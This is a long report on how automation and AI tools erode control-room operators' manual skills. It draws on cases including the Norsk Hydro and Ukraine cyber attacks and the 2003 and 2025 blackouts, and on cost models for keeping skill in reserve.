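Nuclear regulators treat knowledge of a particular plant as essential. A US reactor operator's licence is valid at only one plant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so even an experienced operator who changes plants has to earn a new one.

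Much of what retiring operators know could be written down, such as the fact that a gauge reads high after a cold start. The judgement that a process "looks wrong" before any alarm has sounded is much harder to record, because the operator may not know which combination of readings prompted it.

Some of what retiring workers know is not worth saving. When a coal plant closes or a company replaces an old control system, the knowledge of how to run it loses most of its value. Long service does not guarantee manual skill either. Among airline pilots, recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours, so an operator who last ran the process by hand in 1998 may have little manual skill left at retirement. Their knowledge of the unit's quirks may have lasted better.

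### The console operator

Oil refining shows how automation and retirement combine. A console operator at a petrochemical plant runs the process from control room screens. The screens are part of a distributed control system, a network of controllers that adjusts the equipment. *Combating Worldwide Effects of Automation on Workforce Competency*, by Zugec, Burress and colleagues, describes the job from experience at Chevron, the oil company where most of them worked.

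Console operators need a lot of field experience, meaning time spent working outside on the unit. Someone with that experience can picture the equipment behind a number on the screen. They might know, for example, that a certain bypass valve is stiff and that a colleague will need ten minutes to reach and open it, which affects what the operator should do first.

Automation has taken over much of the console operator's work, which makes the process more reliable. Zugec and colleagues say that passively monitoring the process can leave operators less able to recognise and prevent an upset, a disturbance that pushes the process out of its normal range. Upsets also happen less often, so newer operators have few chances to manage one, and a more experienced colleague may be at the console when one occurs.

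A simplified example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a unit has two serious upsets a year and five crews share the shifts. Each crew then faces an upset about every two and a half years, so an operator with ten years of service has been present for about four. If better automation cuts the rate to one upset every two years, each crew faces one about every ten years. The same operator would typically have been present for only one, and probably watched someone else deal with it.

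Letting the most experienced person handle an emergency is sensible, but when the crew copes well, managers have no reason to ask whether the junior operator could have handled it.

### When one person's skill becomes the organisation's loss

An experienced operator whose manual skills have decayed can restore them fairly easily with practice. Once that operator retires, the successor has to learn those skills for the first time, and there may be nobody left on the crew who can demonstrate the task or notice when the successor does it badly.

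After experienced workers retire, an employer can rebuild general skills with instructors and simulators, but it may never relearn an unrecorded fact about a particular old unit unless the same problem happens again.

The loss is worse when there are few mid-career workers to learn what the veterans know and pass it on. CEWD's 2017 results show such a gap in the main technical jobs outside nuclear power, which include plant operators, technicians, engineers and line workers. At the end of 2016, 47% of these employees had ten years of service or less, only 15% had between sixteen and twenty-five years, and 23% had more than twenty-five.

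National averages also understate the risk to a single control room. Begley's *How do you replace the retiring experts?* describes Midwest ISO, as it was then called, which oversaw the grid in fifteen states and Manitoba. About 80 of its control-room employees worked in six critical jobs that were too complex for new graduates to step into. If those employees were spread evenly, each job had about thirteen people, and three retirements from one job in a year would remove nearly a quarter of its staff. At a small water plant, one operator may look after every system. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that water operators must be able to run equipment manually when a power failure or electrical fault disrupts the plant. If the only operator retires before a replacement starts, the plant loses any knowledge that was not written down.

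The newest AI tools change who counts as experienced. Most people who could run a plant without its older automatic controls have probably left. But nearly everyone now in a grid control room has worked without an AI assistant like California's Genie, so they are in much the same position as the first supervisors of automated plants.

A utility that wants to record how its operators work without AI can still ask people who are doing it now, but that will not always be possible. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that about 8% of power operators will leave each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, about 44% of today's operators would still be in the job after ten years. The share could be higher if most of those leaving are recent hires, or lower if they are mostly older staff.

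### Overlap, shadowing and interviews

The most direct remedy is to hire the successor before the experienced operator leaves. The executives at the 2006 workshop recommended budgeting for extra staff so that the two could work together. For a US power operator, a year of overlap would cost at least one extra salary, now about $105,000 at the median. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says plant operators and dispatchers typically need several years to become fully competent, so a year together would cover only part of that time.

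Overlap should work well for things that happen often, such as cold starts and unreliable gauges, but much less well for emergencies. If a crew faces a serious upset once every ten years, as in the invented refinery, a one-year overlap has about a one in ten chance of including one.

Shadowing has the same limit, and the learner might only watch. FreeState, an electric cooperative in Kansas where at least 40% of the staff have retired since 2017, planned to use shadowing alongside leadership training, according to NRECA. That programme prepares people for leadership, so it doesn't test whether shadowing preserves control-room skill. Bainbridge's point that people learn a process by acting on it suggests it would be better for the newcomer to run the process while the experienced operator watches and comments.

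Employers can also keep experienced people for longer. In the IEEE and Kearney survey, 39% of engineers wanted to move to part-time work, but only 25% of employers offered it. Power Magazine reports that some utilities use augmented reality, which overlays information on a worker's view of the equipment, to let senior technicians guide less experienced colleagues from a distance. Such help only postpones the loss, and it needs a working communications link, which a utility might not have during a cyber attack or a blackout.

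Some companies use structured interviews to try to record what experienced workers know before they leave. At Chevron, according to Zugec and colleagues, expert operators, engineers and managers first agreed on the critical scenarios for each unit. Several experienced operators then worked through each scenario with human factors engineers, who study how people and equipment work together. This method, called task analysis, breaks a response into steps and identifies what a person has to know at each one.

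The teams used the results to correct the written procedures and also gave the results to the simulator programmers. Trainees then practised the scenarios during working hours, responding as if at the live console. The simulators covered everything one operator controlled, not just the largest plant, because an upset in one plant disturbs the others and adds to the operator's workload.

The approach has a clear advantage over filing away an interview transcript because the junior operator has to use the knowledge. But it can cover only the scenarios the experts thought of, and an operator may not be able to explain a judgement even to a skilled interviewer. Zugec and colleagues say the analysis captured experts' implicit knowledge and helped pass it to junior staff, but they give no measurements. They sensibly recommend comparing performance at the end of training with performance after a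 period without training.

A simulated life-support experiment at Hull offers indirect evidence on how well recorded knowledge works under pressure. With a fault-finding guide beside them, people were not clearly less accurate after eight months away, which suggests that written knowledge can help someone who has forgotten. But those who had learned by following procedures had become much slower, unlike those who had learned how the system worked. A record also helps only if the operator has time to consult it and recognises that it is relevant. On Air France 447, neither co-pilot called for the procedure that applied. Teaching people why a veteran does something is therefore likely to be more useful in an emergency than storing a list of what the veteran does.

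### AI assistants trained on veterans' records

A newer proposal is to give a language model the plant's manuals, logs and interview transcripts, so that operators can ask it questions. Southern California Edison's chatbot, Orca, already does something similar for telecommunications engineers. In Power Magazine, David Carter, an analyst at the consultancy RSM US, predicts that generative AI will help companies train workers faster.

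In the call-centre study, agents seemed to keep what they had learned from an AI assistant when the assistant went down. This is the best reason for optimism, because plant operators might learn from an assistant in the same way, at least for common problems.

Emergencies are harder to learn from because a plant might have only five serious upsets on file, whereas the call-centre assistant could draw on a large number of conversations and the company could see which ones had gone well. The plant's log would show that an operator opened a bypass valve at 3:12, but probably not that the operator had ignored a faulty gauge, or had considered shutting down and decided against it. Even a very capable model trained on that log can only guess at the missing reasons, though its guess may be plausible. Companies that want an assistant to explain an expert's decisions will first have to interview the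 expert.

An assistant can still be useful when another AI tool fails. If a grid operator loses its demand forecast but the assistant runs on separate equipment, the crew could ask the assistant how their predecessors estimated demand without a forecasting tool. If both tools use the same network, cloud provider or login system, a single fault could disable both. In a cyber attack, staff might also disconnect a working assistant as a precaution. Utilities can check for shared dependencies before they rely on an assistant as part of their human fallback, in which people do the work when a tool cannot.

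A printed or offline copy of the most important answers would survive more of these failures, but operators would have to know it existed and find the right page quickly. They can use what they have already learned and practised without a network. A utility would therefore probably be better protected by using the records now, to write training scenarios and explain past decisions, than by saving them for an AI failure.

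## What happened when organisations lost their automation?

Organisations rarely switch off all their automation to see whether people can cope, so most evidence on how a human fallback works in practice comes from cyber attacks, technical faults and management decisions. Unlike experiments, these cases involve whole workplaces and real consequences. But nobody had measured people's skills beforehand, and many of the accounts come from the organisations themselves.

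### Accountants who lost their software

The clearest case of lost skill comes from accounting. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish accounting firm with almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, its accountants had used specialised, non-AI software to handle fixed assets such as machinery. In 2015 managers replaced it with a general accounting system that left most of this work to people.

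The work is difficult. A company writes down the value of a machine each year, and Finnish rules let it record a loss in its accounts before claiming it for tax. For example, it might write off €10,000 in its accounts, claim €6,000 on its tax return, and carry the other €4,000 forward. Someone has to track that difference for every asset and report it on the right forms. Mistakes build up over the years and become hard to trace. The old software had done both sets of calculations and filled in the forms.

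The accountants trusted the software with good reason, since the tax office and the auditors did not complain about its reports, and the supplier corrected errors and answered questions. The software had a built-in guide that explained its reasoning, but the accountants rarely opened it. They paid little attention to seminars on changes in tax law because they knew that the supplier would update the program. Built-in explanations may likewise fail to teach the users of an AI advisory tool, since busy people may not read explanations they don't need that day.

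When the company was choosing features for the new system, the accountants could not say what they needed because they did not know everything the old software had been doing. The company left out one function as a "luxury feature" and later learned that it had allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax return. One accountant recalled that nobody noticed the problem for a year.

The accountants recovered the skill by studying the regulations and taking courses at the chamber of commerce. They also copied the old program's finished tax form into a spreadsheet and worked backwards to see how it had produced the figures. They could still view past data in the old program, so they checked their new calculations against it. They solved problems together and wrote manuals, which they could also use to train new staff. For the hardest cases, the company paid the old software's supplier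 for advice.

All this took a lot of time. One accountant, who had previously done mostly general accounting, now spent most of the day on fixed assets. The accounting manager thought that staff understood the work better than before, but still wanted to automate it because doing it manually reduced the company's already thin profit margins.

The study is small. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues did 18 interviews, but only three interviewees, the manager and two accountants, had used both systems. One accountant had done the work by hand before the software arrived and had lost the skill, while the other had never learned it. The case therefore contains one fairly clear example of deskilling and one of never-skilling, both based on people's own accounts. The accountants also resented the change, and the new system would have meant more work even for someone whose skills were intact.

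Recovery depended on resources that an operator may not have during a tool outage. The accountants had months to relearn, a working copy of the old program, and a supplier who still understood the task. A control room that lost its forecasting tool in a cyber attack could at least check its own estimates against past forecasts, if it had kept copies off the network.

### Norsk Hydro's plants on paper

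On 19 March 2019, a cyber attack disabled much of the computer network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company stopped some production and switched other units to manual operation, according to Claims Journal's *Norsk Hydro’s Production Near Normal after Cyber Attack* (2019).

The damage varied across the company. Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into components for customers such as carmakers and builders, had to shut plants. Two days after the attack it was running at half capacity, as Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019) reported. The rolling mills, which make metal sheet, ran mostly as normal. The large Norwegian smelters kept running under partly manual control, as a precaution against the attack spreading to them.

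By 5 April, 17 days after the attack, most operations were back at or near normal output. Billing, invoicing and reporting were still behind, Claims Journal reported. Hydro later estimated its losses at hundreds of millions of Norwegian kroner. *2019*, Hydro's summary of the attack, attributes the most significant losses to Extruded Solutions. The other business areas kept production close to normal, but only through "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures".

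Former employees did help. According to BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record*, Microsoft, which assisted with the recovery, reported that people familiar with older processes came back to work. Staff also worked with pen and paper, and sent photographs of printed warnings to other sites by phone. This is good evidence that retired workers' knowledge was useful, but the plants might have kept running without them, since current staff may have known enough to manage, though more slowly.

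Paper records also helped. In *Ransomware taught key lessons*, an interview by Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, a Hydro representative recommended keeping something on paper that can help maintain activity. The representative also said that keeping the factories' systems separate from the office network had helped Hydro sustain production.

That separation affects what can be learned from the case about manual control. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* says the main problem was that manufacturing sites lost their connection to production systems. If the controllers beside the machines mostly kept working, staff needed to find out what each customer had ordered and which settings to use more than they needed to steady a furnace by hand.

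This may also explain why extrusion suffered most. Extruded Solutions had more than 30,000 customers and operated in 40 countries, so it probably depended heavily on order data. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its crew can carry on for some time without instructions from the office. If so, the difference between the business areas had little to do with their workers' skill.

For control rooms, the Norsk Hydro case is therefore a better guide to losing an information tool, such as the assistant that summarises equipment reports in California, than to losing automatic control. It suggests that people with usable records can keep a process going for weeks without such a tool, but they work much harder and fall behind on less urgent tasks. BTW Media argues that companies should treat manual fallback as a safeguard with measurable limits, and ask how long workarounds could last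 and what unfinished work is building up that production figures don't show.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

In December 2015, a cyber attack on electricity distribution companies in Ukraine cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, and SANS is a cyber security training institute.

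The attack opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect parts of the grid. It also disabled SCADA, the software dispatchers would normally have used to monitor the grid and close the breakers remotely. Field crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers themselves. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that all customers had power again within three to six hours. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, the attack disconnected 30 substations between 3:30 and 4:30 p.m., and crews restored supply to all 80,000 affected customers by 6:56 p.m.

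The blackout lasted a few hours, but according to Lee and Conway in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, the companies had no automation for almost a year. Both helped investigate the attack, and Lee now runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems.

Lee and Conway attribute the quick recovery largely to operators who "still knew how to run things manually". Those operators already knew what to do when lightning or a broken part caused a fault. This fits the research on skill decay, since a crew that often handles ordinary faults is practising the work it would need to do after an attack.

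Besides skill, it helped that the substations still had equipment a person could work by hand and that the companies had enough people to send. Closing a breaker is simple once someone is standing next to it. The harder part is deciding which breakers to close, and in what order, when dispatchers cannot see the grid on their screens and have to work out its state from phone calls. No published measurement shows how much of the speed came from skill rather than from staffing and equipment.

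SANS praised the crews but warned in 2016 that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually. The warning was about distribution grids, and utilities have automated further since.

### Operators who did not know they had lost their alarms

The blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows what can happen when nobody realises that a tool has failed. A joint US-Canadian task force traced its origin to Ohio, where the alarm software in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy stopped working at about 2:14 pm. The operators received no more alarms and assumed that nothing was wrong.

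Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines switched off after sagging into trees that the company had let grow too tall. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Other companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators' own system showed no alarms, and they took well over an hour to realise that it had failed. The company's computer staff were working on servers that had gone down, but did not make clear to the operators that the alarms had stopped working.

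The task force concluded that the operators could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 p.m., when another major line failed. Cutting off customers is a drastic step, but it does not require delicate control. The operators did not take it because they did not know it was needed. Better manual skill would have made little difference unless it had also made them more likely to question a screen that showed no alarms.

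In Ukraine, the blackout made it obvious that something was wrong. But the Ohio operators' alarm system failed silently, as had the take-off warning system on the airliner at Detroit. People can take over only when they know they need to, so a control room must be able to detect a failed tool as well as replace it. A simple check would be a test alarm every ten minutes. If one fails to arrive, the operators know to start watching the lines themselves.

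An AI advisory tool could fail in the same way. Suppose a forecasting tool loses its weather data at noon and keeps using the morning's figures. It still produces a plausible forecast every hour, and the operators have no reason to doubt it until demand turns out very different from the forecast. An outage that blanked the screen would be safer because the operators would know the tool had failed.

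### Recent losses of grid monitoring

Control rooms lose their monitoring more often than one would guess from the number of blackouts. NERC, which sets and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, analysed 521 events from October 2013 to April 2019 in which a company lost functions of its energy management system. Operators use this software to monitor the grid and control equipment remotely. Companies reported nearly eight events a month, and because reporting was voluntary, the true number was probably higher.

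NERC also publishes short accounts of such events so that other companies can learn from them. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced one in June 2026 about a SCADA failover. A failover, which is a switch from a system to its backup, is supposed to prevent an outage but can also cause one. NERC's *Control Network Communication Path* (2015) describes a company that was practising a failover when the traffic overloaded the link between its control centre and its data centre. The operators could no longer monitor or control their part of the grid.

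Backups can also fail because they depend on each other. *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), from PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, summarises three cases in which control centres lost contact with each other. In one, maintenance on a backup power supply shut down a firewall. In another, a broken connection led two servers to act as the main server at the same time, and their databases no longer matched. In the third, a link carried data in only one direction. The servers appeared healthy although they were not sending anything, a kind of failure that operators are likely to miss.

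One utility's control room lost monitoring and control after staff replaced a failed satellite clock, which the control system used to keep time (Dajewski, 2025, *NERC Lessons Learned*). The new clock was 1,024 weeks, or nearly twenty years, behind, and the outage began when staff made the servers follow it. It lasted until they disconnected the clock and reconfigured the servers.

These outages can last for hours. In August 2012, a router fault cut Florida's grid coordinators off from their monitoring system, and they did not regain full access for three hours, according to White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* includes a 2023 case in which SCADA communications were down for 11.5 hours.

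NERC's *Loss of Monitoring or Control Capability due to Power Supply Failure* (2019) concludes that the loss of monitoring reduced operators' situation awareness in all seven outages it covers, even when customers still had power. Operators usually respond to such a loss by switching to another working copy of the same tools. In the cases that PJM summarises, staff moved to alternate control centres, and the recommended improvements were mostly to servers, power supplies and communications. These events therefore test a company's backup systems more than its operators' ability to run the grid without those tools.

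### Running a grid by telephone

Utilities have considered what they would do if the backups failed too. The North American Transmission Forum's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) examines a scenario in which several regions lose all monitoring and control for several days. The forum, an association of transmission companies, compares the fallback to a spare tyre, which gets a car to a garage but is not meant for a long journey.

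Without automatic readings, an operator who wanted to know the voltage at a substation would need someone there to read the meter and phone in the number. Suppose a company has 40 important substations and wants a reading from each every fifteen minutes. The control room would receive 160 calls an hour, or nearly three a minute, and each reading could be up to fifteen minutes old, whereas SCADA normally collects such readings every few seconds.

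The forum asked companies to rank eleven capabilities by how much they would need them. Voice communication with outside organisations came first, followed by voice communication within the company. The forum warned that working this way would be less reliable, and that crews could not keep it up indefinitely and would also be needed for repairs. Existing procedures might not cover an outage of many days.

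Forecasting of demand and wind came last of the eleven. Forecasting is now one of grid companies' main uses of machine learning, so this is mildly reassuring about AI. It suggests that operators could do without those tools in the first hours of an emergency. But the survey dates from 2017 and covered a crisis in which operators would have lost nearly everything else as well. A grid with more wind power and batteries probably depends more on good forecasts, especially if only the forecasting tool fails and everyone expects normal service to continue.

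FERC (2017), the US federal energy regulator, studied the harder problem of restoring the grid without SCADA after a blackout. Its staff, working with NERC, visited eight utilities. All eight said they could carry out their restoration plans, but the work would take longer and need many more people in the field. Power station staff would control the frequency from their own equipment and report it by phone. Some utilities would send line workers and construction staff to watch substations, a job those workers do not normally do.

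After a blackout, operators usually restart the grid as separate islands, each with its own power stations, and then join them together. Some of the utilities said that without SCADA they might keep the islands separate for longer, so that a mistake in one could not bring down the rest. Running the process in a simpler way is a sensible response to losing a tool, and it takes less skill than running everything as before.

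However, FERC's findings are about plans, and the study team chose volunteer utilities partly because they seemed competent and had experience of emergencies. The utilities also warned that mobile networks might be overloaded in a large blackout and that satellite phones have a delay that makes conversation difficult. A crew with excellent manual skills could still fail because nobody could reach it.

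None of the organisations described here lost an AI advisory tool. The call-centre agents kept working through outages of their AI assistant, but a slow answer to one customer does not make the next call harder, whereas a delay in dealing with one overloaded line on a grid can overload the others.

### Why successful recoveries dominate the record

The table sets out who could do the work after each loss, and how outsiders came to know about it.

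| Loss | Duration | People who could do the work | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting software, Finland | Permanent | One accountant who had once done it by hand, and the supplier's advisers | Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed staff |
| Norsk Hydro's network | Near-normal output after 17 days | Current staff, with help from former employees | Company statements and news reports |
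| Grid control, Ukraine | Up to 6 hours of blackout, almost a year without automation | Crews used to ordinary faults | Company statements and outside investigators |
| Alarms, Ohio | Well over an hour before operators realised | Operators who did not know they needed to act | Official inquiry |
| Grid monitoring, Florida | 3 hours | Grid coordinators, without access to their main system | The organisation reported a possible breach of the rules |

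Companies have more reason to publicise a good recovery than a bad one. Hydro, for example, published a story about its employees' creative solutions while it was still dealing with the attack. In a hypothetical case, 100 companies lose their automation, and 60 cope well while 40 struggle. If 30 of the successful companies describe what happened and only 5 of the others do, 86% of the public accounts will be of companies that coped well, although the true figure is 60%.

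The largest failures are an exception, because a blackout that affects 50 million people leads to an inquiry whether or not the utility wants one. The cases most likely to be missing from the record are those in between, where people kept things running but worked slowly, made mistakes or wasted material. The Finnish accountants' missing allocations were a failure of this kind, and outsiders know about them only because researchers happened to be interviewing staff there about automation.

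An outage that passes without harm may also be weak evidence of operators' skill. SANS's analyst had seen many utilities lose SCADA without any interruption to supply, because a distribution grid keeps delivering power until something changes its state. If nothing goes wrong while SCADA is down, operators have little to do.

An outage tests operators only if they have to step in while it lasts, which greatly reduces the number of real tests. Suppose operators need to act urgently once every 300 hours on average, and an outage lasts three hours. If the two are unrelated, operators would have to step in during only about one outage in a hundred, or about five out of 500. Outages and emergencies are more likely to coincide in a storm or an attack, so an uneventful record on ordinary days is a poor guide to how operators would perform in those conditions.

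Most of the accounts also do not describe how well individual operators performed. NERC's lessons explain why a server or a clock failed so that other companies can avoid the same fault. To learn from an outage how well its operators manage without automation, a company would have to record details such as how long they took to notice the loss, what they did first, and which information they could not find.

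How long ago the work was automated also matters. In Ukraine, the crews still knew how to work manually. At Norsk Hydro, people who knew the older processes were willing to return. At the Finnish company, one accountant had at least done the work before. These recoveries relied on skills that people had gained before the work was automated, or that frequent faults had kept in use. In the United States, most of the operators who worked before today's automation have left, so a similar outage there could now go worse, even with the same equipment and written procedures.

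Outages of newer AI tools will probably look reassuring at first for the same reason, since today's grid operators can go back to methods they remember. These operators' success would not be evidence that those hired after the tools arrived could do the same in 2040.

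## How much manual skill is worth keeping?

Keeping operators able to work without their tools costs money. They need paid time to practise away from the process, or they practise on the live process and lose some of the benefit of automation. The recoveries in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro show that a human fallback can be valuable, but not that it is worth its cost everywhere. There is a serious case for spending much less on it.

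### Automation may prevent more harm than lost skill causes

Deskilling may be a smaller risk than relying on manual control. Flying became much safer while pilots flew less by hand. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) gives the newer example of Waymo's driverless cars, which have lower crash rates than human benchmarks. Human specialists still give guidance remotely when a car meets an ambiguous road.

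This is a good argument against refusing to automate, but a weaker one for letting skills lapse, because an owner can automate and also pay for practice. Practice is worthwhile if it prevents enough harm to justify its expense and any harm that live practice can cause.

As an invented example, suppose a plant has one upset per 10,000 hours under automation, one per 1,000 hours when practised operators run it by hand, and one per 100 hours when out-of-practice operators do. The automation is down for 10 hours a year. Keeping all the operators in practice would prevent 0.09 upsets a year during outages. But if that takes 200 hours a year of running the live plant by hand, the practice would cause 0.18 extra upsets, twice as many as it prevents, so the operators should not practise on that plant. A simulator would change the answer, because mistakes on it harm nobody.

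### Some failures are too fast for people

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in over twenty years. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the findings of an expert panel of European grid operators and regulators. The voltage rose too high and generators disconnected, although nobody had lost an automated tool. Some of those generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected.

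Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to connect them manually. They had disconnected some earlier, when the voltage was low, and had about 58% of the reactor capacity connected at 12:32. A transformer serving several generators near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57. Twenty-four seconds later, Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. Even well-practiced operators could not have decided which reactors to connect, and connected them, in that time. The panel was right to recommend automatic control of shunt reactors.

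People had more time before and after those seconds. In the previous half hour, operators in Spain and France had calmed two episodes of power swinging back and forth across the grid. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, their measures worked but also pushed the voltage up. Restoring power afterwards took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. Attempts to restart several Spanish regions from their own power stations failed, so they had to wait for power from their neighbours. Faulty voice links and uncontrolled solar generation contributed, so skill was not the only problem. But the panel also asked grid companies and power producers to train together for restoration at least every three years.

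The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has turned the speed argument into a design rule. Its guide *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) covers faults that need a response in less than about thirty minutes, which safety systems should handle automatically. Operators may still start a safety system early, or step in if it fails, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly.

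ONR chose the thirty-minute period because people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault appears, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The period starts when the plant alerts the operator. It is not based on measurements of how long operators take.

Such a rule can leave time for some loss of skill, as an invented example shows. A safety system must start within 50 minutes of the alert, and the crew needs 20 minutes to diagnose the fault and 10 to act. The designer cannot count on manual action before minute 30, so the plan has the crew finishing at minute 40, with 10 minutes to spare. In the Hull life-support experiment, people who had learned procedures took 42% longer to diagnose faults after eight months away. The same slowdown here would lengthen diagnosis to about 28 minutes, and the crew would still finish by minute 40.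 If diagnosis took 45 minutes, the crew would finish at minute 55, five minutes too late.

The speed argument therefore justifies automating the first response, but not diagnosis and restoration, which are slower and would make up most of the control room operators' work in a long outage.

### Some old skills have become obsolete

People have given up many skills without disaster. Arithmetic is often cited as an example, but schools kept teaching it after calculators arrived, as *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which students who used calculators became better at calculation and problem solving. These results are therefore evidence for using a tool alongside practice, not for dropping the practice. Margondai and colleagues also cite a study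 in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years.

In 2006, the US Navy stopped training its fleet to find a ship's position by measuring the angles of stars with a sextant, because satellites made the skill seem unnecessary. It resumed the training for ship navigators in 2011. By 2015 it was rebuilding the course for enlisted sailors because of the growing threat of cyber attacks, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported. An instructor at the Naval Academy said that computers were great but "there's no backup".

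The Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times, or in 2006, according to the U.S. Navy. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports an instructor's estimate that the Navy went about ten years without teaching it, which left new lieutenants untrained in the skill.

The Navy could revive the skill because the method is the same on every ship and textbooks describe it. A plant would find it much harder to recover what a retired operator knew about one old boiler.

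A skill is safe to drop when no plausible failure would bring the old task back. If a company replaces a hand-operated valve with one that has no handwheel, nobody will need to turn it by hand. Navigation by the stars did not meet this test, since a crew without satellite signals still has to find its way. Most control-room skills do not meet it, because someone still has to control the process when the AI tool is down.

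*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that people can always relearn a skill if they turn out to need it. In its model, people do a task either with their own skill or with AI, and tend to copy whoever is more successful. Practice builds their skill, and relying on AI erodes it. Heavy and light use of AI can both be stable across the population. A temporary advantage for AI, such as low prices, can push people into heavy use, and they may stay there after prices return to normal because they are no longer good enough at the task to go back.

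Unlike the people in the model, an employer can order everyone to train, as the Navy did, but it would still have to pay for the relearning. A utility that cuts practice because a tool is cheap this year may therefore be in a weak position when the supplier raises the price.

### A second system or a safe shutdown may be better value

An organisation could instead spend its practice money on a second tool, or on equipment that makes the process safe when the first tool fails. Gan and Gan accept that this can reduce the skill an organisation needs to almost nothing. This holds only if the second tool is good enough, or if the organisation can safely delay its decision or suspend the service.

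How much a second tool helps depends on how independent it is of the first. If two forecasting tools are each down 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If one in ten of the first tool's failures also disables the second, that rises to more than nine hours. The grid companies whose backup servers shared a network link or a clock had this problem. Two AI tools can also be wrong together while both are running, for example if they rely on the same outdated map of the grid.

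In 2026 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, finalised licensing rules, known as Part 53, that create a category of reactor whose safety does not depend on human action. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* requires these designs to meet the safety standards without any help from operators. No credible human error may disable their safety features, and equipment failures must not make manual operation necessary. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that such plants have less need of site-specific operator licensing.

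The regulator relaxes its requirements for operators only after the owner has demonstrated that the plant is safe without skilled intervention. An owner who lets skills fade because a backup will probably work has not demonstrated this.

Safe shutdown is the best alternative where stopping costs little, as Bainbridge advised. But a reactor that shuts down stops supplying the grid, and someone has to restart it. A company that relies on shutdown should therefore keep its operators practised at restarting.

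### Why a better tool can leave people less able to replace it

These arguments leave open how much skill to keep where people do have to take over. Gan and Gan modelled that choice mathematically. In their model, an organisation has to catch a certain kind of error, such as a flaw in a software change. An automated checker helps its staff, but sometimes the checker is down and they have to catch the errors without it.

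Detection depends on the total evidence from three sources: what anyone could see without special training, the staff's specialist skill (K), and what the checker adds (G). With the values that Gan and Gan chose for their illustration, the chance of catching an error is:

detection = Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

The 0.25 is the evidence available to untrained people, and 1.645 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below the result. G is zero during an outage.

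Because the three sources of evidence add together, skill improves detection less when the checker already supplies plenty. If practice raises the staff's K from 2 to 3, their detection rate rises by 12 percentage points with no checker, 7.5 points with a weak checker (G = 2.25), and only about 0.1 points with a very good one (G = 16). A manager who compares that last gain with the cost of practice will probably cancel the practice.

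Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. Each chooses the practice and training that minimise its total cost, including the harm from missed errors. The table shows where each ends up after a long spell without an outage, and what happens when the checker then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Staff skill (K) | Detection with checker | Detection at start of outage | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
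|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

In the simulation, moving from the least to the most informative checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% when the checker first fails. People with no specialist training would catch 12.6%. The parameters are illustrative, so the direction of these changes is useful, but a real control room should not be expected to match their size.

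The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error. If the organisation with the intermediate checker bore only 30% of that cost, it would keep so little skill that its detection rate at the start of an outage would be 23% instead of 50%. A utility that does not pay for most of the damage a blackout causes its customers has a similar incentive to keep less skill.

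The organisations start rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails, and within ten periods the gap between best and worst shrinks to 6 points. A period has no set length in the model. If training takes a month to help, that recovery comes too late for a one-day outage.

A better tool does not always have this effect. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for instance by producing results only an expert can interpret. The effect can also reverse within the model when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms (under about 2.3%) and people and the checker together still miss more than half of the errors.

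The model covers spotting errors once staff know the tool is down, but leaves out situation awareness and manual control. It therefore applies better to a grid operator checking whether planned equipment outages would be dangerous together than to an operator steadying an oscillating process.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

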